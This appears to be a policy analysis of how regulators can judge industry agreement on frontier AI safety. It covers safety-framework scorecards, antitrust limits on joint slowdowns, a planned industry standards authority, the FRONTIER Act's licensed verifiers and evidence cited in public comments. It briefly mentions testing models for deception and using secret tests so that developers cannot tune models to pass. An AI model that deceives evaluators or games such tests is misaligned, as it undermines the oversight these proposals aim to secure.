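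Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured these weaknesses in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them.

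Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
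| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling may be more useful to a regulator than the median, because one company's commitment is some evidence that others could make it, even if most have not. In governance, good practices such as outside audits exist, but few companies adopt them. In risk analysis, even the best commitments are weak, and there may be no mature practice to copy. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

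The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed policy would score better than a careful one with a vague policy. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although it had committed in its framework to share the results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The choice of criteria affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and other evidence, gave them 5% and 20%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers a broader range of safety work, ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest.

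### Whether unity brings influence

A united industry often influences the detailed rules an agency writes. *Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules* (McKay and Yackee, 2007) studied public comments on 40 US federal rules and found that agencies tended to move the final rule towards the side that dominated the comments. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee, 2012) combined a survey of groups that had lobbied on federal rules with an analysis of the rulemaking documents, and found that coalitions had more influence when their member groups agreed.

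Research on the European Union suggests the same. *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying* (Klüver, 2011) analysed 2,696 interest groups across 56 policy issues and found that groups on the larger side of an issue were more likely to get what they wanted. *Issues, Preferences and Ties* (Bunea, 2013) examined the Commission's consultations on environmental policy and also found that a group's success depended partly on how its position compared with everyone else's.

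These studies cannot fully separate the effect of influence from the effect of good arguments. If every company objects to the same paragraph, the paragraph may be wrong, and the agency might have corrected it even if only one company had written.

Mark Smith reached a very different conclusion about legislation in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce between 1953 and 1996 to identify issues that united American business, and found that business did not reliably win on them. The issues that unite all of business, such as taxes and labour law, are usually prominent and ideological, so voters notice them and politicians follow public opinion. Narrow measures that matter to one industry attract much less attention.

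Both patterns could apply to frontier AI. The public can follow a debate about whether companies should have to stop training a dangerous model, and a united industry may lose it. It takes a specialist to judge how many attempts a tester should make before declaring a model safe, so few people may challenge the answer companies agree on.

Some of this research may not apply to AI. The studies covered many organisations, but there are only a few frontier developers, so regulators can learn little from counting comments. Those developers also hold most of the test results, which could give even a single firm a great deal of influence. Business groups usually unite to resist regulation, whereas in 2026 several leading developers publicly called for restraint.

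### How agreement can mislead

Companies can all overlook the same danger. Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most of the companies' frameworks followed the same Seoul pledge, and the companies could read earlier ones, so twelve similar lists of risks are much weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements.

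Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards under version 2.2 of its policy if another developer had passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's framework also lets it consider how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors have already released. Such a clause is reasonable because a company that holds back alone loses business and may do little for public safety. But if several companies have one, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

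*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, could avoid such a race to the bottom. Whether they do will depend on how strict the standards are. A regulator can learn more by asking each company separately for the strictest standard it could accept than by reading only the compromise they reach.

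Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, also Chinese, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Several of these companies release open weights and cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A practice that relies on monitoring users may have the support of every company with a published framework and still be useless for these models. Some open-weight developers, including Meta and NVIDIA, have published frameworks.

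**Shared wording can hide disagreement.** Ziosi and colleagues found companies using "red-teaming" both for searching for new risks and for testing whether safeguards hold. Two companies could therefore support mandatory red-teaming but expect it to involve different work. Vague wording also makes agreement easier to reach. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The version that replaced it refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which almost any developer could accept.

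A regulator can check for hidden disagreement by giving every company the same hypothetical test result and asking whether it would release the model, and with which safeguards. For example, the result might be that 30% of novices using the model complete a difficult laboratory task, compared with 20% of those using the internet. If their answers differ, the companies agree on a standard's wording but not on how to apply it.

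### What competition law lets rivals agree

Developers may also stop short of agreement for fear of breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The legal risk grows as companies move up the scale. Sharing a test method is usually fairly safe, but an agreement among rivals to delay their models looks much more like an agreement to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement.

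A good motive does not by itself make an agreement among competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that the ban was unlawful.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no competition problem if anyone may take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and access to it is fair. A binding pact among a few leading developers would not meet those conditions.

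#### The 2026 request for an exemption

In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed an antitrust exemption for work on AI security risks. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their technology. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also permit agreements whose only purpose is to reduce the risks it covers.

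The waiver that Anthropic's Dario Amodei requested in a 12 September essay was more contentious, because it would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours. But OpenAI said that it did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and that the three had already been talking for several weeks.

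Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI. The complaint uses Amodei's public remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that his company would not wait for one. Whatever its merits, the case gives companies a reason to say less in public, so a regulator may see less agreement than exists.

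Officials were mostly unconvinced that companies needed an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That statement may not protect an agreement about release dates or the pace of development.

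Supporters of clearer protection reply that fear alone can prevent cooperation. Just Security calls antitrust concerns a central factor in deterring developers from working together on AI risks, though it accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also contribute. OpenAI talked with its rivals for weeks, which suggests that the fear does not stop every conversation. It more plausibly hinders agreement on consequences, such as a joint pause.

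PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies shared the Federal Trade Commission chairman's concern that an exemption could strengthen the largest developers. Companies already have a narrower option, which is to describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. ProMarket notes that the department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicines. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out.

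By September, senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The debate continued into mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether coordinated slowing should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

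Companies can already jointly ask a regulator to set a binding threshold. US antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government, even from competitors who would benefit, but this protection does not cover everything that happens in a private standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. A regulator that wants developers to agree on when to stop can therefore invite a joint proposal, test it against the evidence and impose the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying the law and would not need a pact with its rivals.

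## Judging whether an organisation has the standing to speak

A joint proposal from several developers usually reaches a regulator through an organisation, such as a standards committee, a trade body or a testing group. The regulator can judge the proposal on its merits, but it also has to decide how much extra weight to give it because of who sent it. A limit on hacking ability deserves more of this extra weight if dozens of national standards bodies have voted for it than if it appears in a paper by three companies.

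### Writing a standard, supplying evidence and certifying a company

An organisation that writes a standard makes choices that may burden people who had no part in the drafting. The regulator should therefore ask who could take part and how the organisation dealt with objections.

An organisation that only supplies evidence does not need a balanced membership. A small group with strong opinions about AI can produce an excellent measurement of how well a model hacks, provided it has good access to the model and publishes enough detail for others to check the result.

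Certifying means vouching that a particular company meets a standard. The certifier has to be independent of that company, and somebody must be able to punish the certifier for careless work.

An organisation can be qualified to supply technical evidence but not to decide what level of risk is acceptable. For example, engineers at the Frontier Model Forum's member companies know a great deal about testing for biological risks, so the Forum's technical reports are useful evidence. But that knowledge gives them no special claim to decide how much biological risk the public should accept.

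The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends separating safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the start. Former AI chiefs from NIST and the National Security Agency wrote it with a colleague. Under their proposal, AI companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, but not the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Somebody else, most likely taxpayers or a foundation, would have to pay for those.

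### The formal tests

In the United States, Circular A-119 sets the test for whether a document counts as a voluntary consensus standard, which federal agencies must use or explain why not. The body that wrote it needs:

- openness, so that anyone with an interest can take part on equal terms and see how the work proceeds;
- balance, with a broad range of participants and no single interest dominating the decisions;
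- due process, including public procedures, adequate notice, time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving conflicting views;
- an impartial appeals process for complaints about procedure; and
- consensus, meaning general agreement after fair consideration of objections.

The Frontier Model Forum fails on openness because of its entry rule. Balance is harder to judge. Even when anyone may join a committee, three developers may dominate it without breaking a rule if they employ most of the people with the time and knowledge to write its text.

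The EU, by contrast, names the bodies in law. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce a harmonised standard, however good another group's work is. Regulation 1025/2012 also requires the three to make it easier for small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups to take part, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent them. Under a 2022 amendment, only delegates of national standards bodies can cast the main votes on standards that the Commission requests. The change mattered most at ETSI, where companies are themselves members.

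### What the formal tests leave out

These tests deal mainly with procedure. A committee could pass all of them and still depend on one company's donations, or have no member who has ever tested an unreleased model.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the funding of such organisations to that of credit rating agencies. A company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it, and the agencies lost public trust over this arrangement in the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator can usefully ask whether a funder could withdraw its money after an unwelcome result. Three companies that contribute voluntarily could, so a fee that every developer must pay by law is much safer, even though the money comes from the same industry.

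Even a competent auditor can establish little without access to the company's information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, the paper recommends the second level, which involves more non-public information and an assessment of the whole company. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

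Developers usually grant evaluators access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that wants to test the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A regulator should therefore ask what the evaluator did not see, and whether the developer could remove anything from the findings.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects the firms auditing US public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Many of the paper's co-authors work for groups that evaluate AI or campaign for audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for such work.

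The table applies these tests to five bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is its European counterpart, whose standards for high-risk AI have arrived late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| Body | Who decides | Who pays | Access to unreleased models | Who can correct it | Best suited to |
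|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | National bodies and participants' employers | None of its own | ISO and IEC, on appeal | Writing general standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | Much the same, with some EU support | None of its own | The Commission, before it cites a standard | Writing harmonised standards, so far for high-risk systems |
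| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Through its members | Its members | Supplying evidence and draft methods |
| METR | Its own leadership | Mainly donors; developers have given free model access and computing credits | When developers agree | No regulator, though others can check its published methods | Supplying evidence |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not announced | Not announced; the original proposal relied mostly on industry | Not announced | No government body, under the September plan | Too early to say |

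The committees with the most balanced procedures have no models to test, while the groups that know the models best either are companies or depend on companies for access. A regulator can use both, for example by taking a test method from an evaluator, asking an open committee to review it, and setting the pass mark itself.

### From the G7 to an authority without government oversight

In June 2026, the US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both worldwide overnight, according to TechCentral. Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Developers therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want a predictable test before release.

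On 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and other AI companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian in France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter" in their approach to AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, advised governments to accept the offer only if government and civil society take part and the resulting standards are enforceable.

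#### What Hassabis proposed in July

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), Hassabis set out how such a body could work. The United States would establish it under federal oversight, with FINRA as the model. Industry would provide most of the money because the body would need to hire excellent researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models, regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights are open. Other models would be exempt. It would then work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test frontier models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. At first it would develop tests in consultation with the developers, but later it would build its own secret tests so that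 companies could not tune their models to pass.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol was shown to be effective, a model would have to pass the test before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis did not specify who would decide that the protocol was effective and so make the test mandatory. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

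Hassabis was also vague about who would control the board. TechCentral describes a board with an independent majority, but he wrote only that it would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. A board with two independent members out of fifteen would fit his description.

#### Who agreed, and on what

Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Peers also names Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey and two investors as supporters in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. They were all endorsing a principle and an outline, as nobody had yet published a threshold, a budget or a list of board members that they might have disputed.

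In a June essay, Amodei had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that his agency could block model releases from the day it opened. Under the Hassabis plan, by contrast, a developer could refuse the test without penalty until it became compulsory.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body. The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

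By 24 September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning to go ahead without it, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that they had considered several well-known people for chief executive but that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers. The July plan would eventually have kept a model that failed its tests off the US market, but the reported September version includes no such consequence.

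The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Aggregator sites give conflicting accounts of its status, but The Information, which broke the story, reported only a target date. A regulator cannot assess the authority until the companies announce its launch and publish its rules.

### What gives FINRA and FASB their authority

FINRA is a private organisation, but it can fine brokers and expel them because Congress built a legal structure around it. The Securities Exchange Act, as amended in 1938, lets an association of brokers register with the SEC if its rules meet certain conditions, including fair representation of its members. Four features of the law matter most:

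1. Almost every broker that deals with the public must join, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by leaving.
2. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most need the SEC's approval.
3. Anyone FINRA disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
4. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself, and can suspend or revoke its registration.

FINRA's public governors must also outnumber its industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentions a remaining worry, "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from the public's priorities.

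In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body probably could not lawfully use such a power on its own. A private AI authority that wanted to keep a model off the market would likewise need a government agency to review its decision.

A body that three companies set up by themselves starts with none of this. It can bind its members by contract and expel those that break the rules, but an expelled developer could keep releasing models.

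At least three federal agencies have explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Fortune (2026) mistakenly describes the SEC as the only one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association under a similar law, and the federal energy regulator approves binding reliability standards that a private body writes for the power grid. Congress could therefore place an AI authority under a body that knows more about technology than the SEC does, though in each of these cases Congress had to act first.

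The comparison with brokers also has technical limits. FINRA mostly checks conduct that its rules can define in advance, such as whether a broker misled a customer. Frontier AI has no settled science of measurement, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model. An AI authority would hold unreleased models or test results from every leading developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

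#### FASB, which writes rules but does not police them

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting standards that US public companies must follow, but it does not audit or punish anyone. The SEC has treated its standards as authoritative since 1973. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set conditions for this recognition. A recognised body must be private and have trustees who serve the public interest, most of them with no recent ties to an accounting firm. It must also be able to change its standards promptly by majority vote. In 2003 the SEC formally found that FASB met the conditions.

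Congress also changed FASB's funding by requiring public companies to pay an annual fee, so no company can threaten to stop contributing because it dislikes a standard. The SEC reviews FASB's budget each year and keeps the power to write accounting rules itself.

US accounting thus separates the jobs that Hassabis would largely combine. FASB writes the standards, private firms audit the accounts, a separate board inspects the auditors, and the SEC enforces the law. The weak point, which the main AI bill in Congress shares, is that companies still pay their own auditors.

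### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether developers' safeguards are good enough. In the bill's July text, the duties grow with the developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Size | Outside check |
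|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | No compulsory audit, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, as well as the yearly audit |

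A developer with a weak framework could pass the yearly audit by following that framework. In the licensed assessment, by contrast, the verification organisation must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally.

Under the spending thresholds, a company that trained a dangerous model for $2 billion would escape the licensed assessment. More such models could escape it if training costs fall. The bill lets the official in charge raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

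#### How licensing would work

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its test methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrective action, and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.

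The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, among other things, the organisation lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the organisation could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Developers would have to give their verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit it first. The verifier could not block a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori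 Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. Leaving the decision to the Secretary fits the rule that an agency may take outside advice but must make the decision itself.

Under the bill, verifiers judge safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deciding whether faster drug discovery outweighs a small chance of a pandemic is a political judgement. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations narrowed the standard considerably, private verifiers would end up making policy.

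#### The conflict-of-interest rules

The bill forbids any financial interest between the yearly auditor and the developer, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. It leaves most of the detail about verification organisations to regulations, which must require them to disclose their funding and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. A senior official must also certify in each report that the organisation is free from conflicts of interest. Subcontractors would face the same obligations.

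The developer would still choose its verifier, and supporters regard competition between verifiers as a strength. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023, and in which the government sets the objective and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill's decision not to write one testing method into law.

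Developers may also avoid strict verifiers. Very few companies would meet the top threshold, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. Supporters answer that the fear of losing a licence will keep verifiers honest. That fear works best when failures are frequent enough to expose poor work, as in building inspection, but catastrophes are rare and a lax verifier could prosper for years. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments, which can include checks on earlier findings, is therefore an important safeguard, though having the government assign verifiers to developers would be a stronger one.

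#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees. OpenAI backed the bill's independent audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before supported a federal duty of this kind, though it endorsed only parts of the bill. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

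The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

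### Should the industry regulate itself?

The best argument for an industry body is that developers employ most of the people who can test frontier models properly, and few governments can match their salaries or computing budgets. This is a good reason for industry to fund the body, but a weaker reason to let industry govern it. A law can require companies to fund a body without giving them control over how it spends the money, as with FASB.

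A private body can also update its tests faster. Hassabis suggested doing so perhaps every quarter, whereas a federal rule that has to go through public comment can take years. But a private body can weaken its tests just as quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic needed nobody's permission to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. An agency could get much of the benefit of speed by setting the required level of safety in a rule and letting an outside body update the test methods, subject to review.

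Supporters can also point out that Congress has passed nothing, so the alternative to self-regulation may be no common testing at all. Wheeler worries that a process confined to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". He cites international standards on money laundering and bank capital, which worked because countries and banks that ignored them suffered real consequences. These examples support the case for enforcement, but governments and public regulators wrote those standards, so the examples give little reason to trust a body run by companies.

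Smaller companies have a different fear. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Cohere has its own interests, having scored lowest in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks. Hassabis's exemption for non-frontier models partly answers the complaint, since most small firms would never face the tests. However, the new body would also choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and could change them so that a rival catching up with the dominant laboratories had to take the tests. Independent members would need a majority on that decision in particular.

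A voluntary body could also do little about developers that stay outside it. Hassabis wants the tests to cover models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. A government agency could not recall open weights after publication either, but it could bar companies from offering an untested model commercially in its own market, which a private body cannot do.

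Foreign regulators have reason to be cautious about the body even if the US government backs it. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the arbiter of international standards. Government backing could also expose the body to political pressure from Washington. It would leave in place the export-control powers that the administration used in June, so a developer could pass every test and still lose access to its market.

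If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI launches under the September plan, regulators could learn a lot from its test methods and incident reports. But they would have no good reason to defer to its pass marks until outsiders could help set them and a public body could overrule them.

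## What evidence reaches regulators and how they use it

A regulator that will not accept an industry body's pass mark without checking it has to examine the evidence behind it. In the United States, companies, universities and campaign groups submit some of that evidence as public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what public comments about AI cite.

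### What commenters cite

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for dockets on AI. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that dealt closely with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They then removed mass mailings, attached documents and everything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments.

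To find the citations, they gave a language model a few worked examples and had it extract every hyperlink, footnote and reference, along with the sentence each one supported. They checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct, and the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations in those documents, so the counts are approximate.

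Longer comments cite more sources, so a raw count would mainly reflect length. The researchers used negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that vary a lot, to estimate how many sources each type of commenter would cite in comments of equal length. They also adjusted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract unusually many citations. A business cites about four sources in a comment of typical length. The table shows other commenters' citation rates relative to business, where 1 means the same rate.

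| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

\* The difference from business could be due to chance.

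For research articles, the paper's text gives universities a ratio of 7.84, but its chart gives 8.16. The chart's figure is the one that matches the printed confidence interval of 4.56 to 14.60. That interval is too wide to support anything more precise than "about eight times".

Trade associations cite law and government documents far more often than individual companies do. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations and file more informal comments themselves, in which case an agency that read only the companies' comments would underestimate the industry's case.

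The low figure for business does not prove that companies supply less information. "Business" covers companies in general, few of which build frontier models. The study also counts citations, so a developer that described its own unpublished test and cited nothing would score zero. A link to a technical report on the developer's website could count as a website, in the same broad category as a news story.

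Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when they were cited. No type of commenter cited preprints reliably more than another. Journals or conferences later published 43.5% of the distinct preprints, and more may follow because many were recent. An agency that ignored preprints would miss a large part of the research on AI, so it needs staff who can judge a paper's methods themselves.

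Many commenters also cite their own work, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 54.8% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups. Citing yourself is reasonable if you ran the only test of its kind, but an agency that sees the same finding in five comments should check whether all five got it from one organisation.

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to argue for one policy, while an "honest broker" uses it to widen the range of options considered. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source. The data don't establish this, because the study did not record which options the commenters favoured, and a campaign group could cite varied sources that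 all support the same option.

The study measures the supply of evidence, but not whether any of it changed an official's mind. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation. The study also leaves out private contact, such as meetings and lobbying, where companies have a large advantage. The finding that businesses do not overwhelm agencies with technical information in their comments is therefore weak evidence of what they provide elsewhere.

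### What officials do with comments

Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators for *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking* (2024). According to Tran and colleagues, these officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The EPA also advises commenters to describe their assumptions and provide technical information.

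Agencies often respond to a comment without changing the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the citation came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that appeared to be aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

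Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes in response to comments more often. On rules with a large economic impact, they made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests significantly less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed their policy in response.

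An older study suggests that the changes agencies do make tend to favour companies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared comments on about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the final texts. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. If an agency cited 300 comments and changed its rule in response to 100 of them, Love's method would record no change in two-thirds of cases. If 70 of those 100 changes suited business, the Yackees' method would record a bias towards business, and both results would be correct. Shapiro's higher rate of change includes clarifications, which require little of an agency. The survey recorded what former officials of one agency said they valued,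 which may differ from what influenced them at the time.

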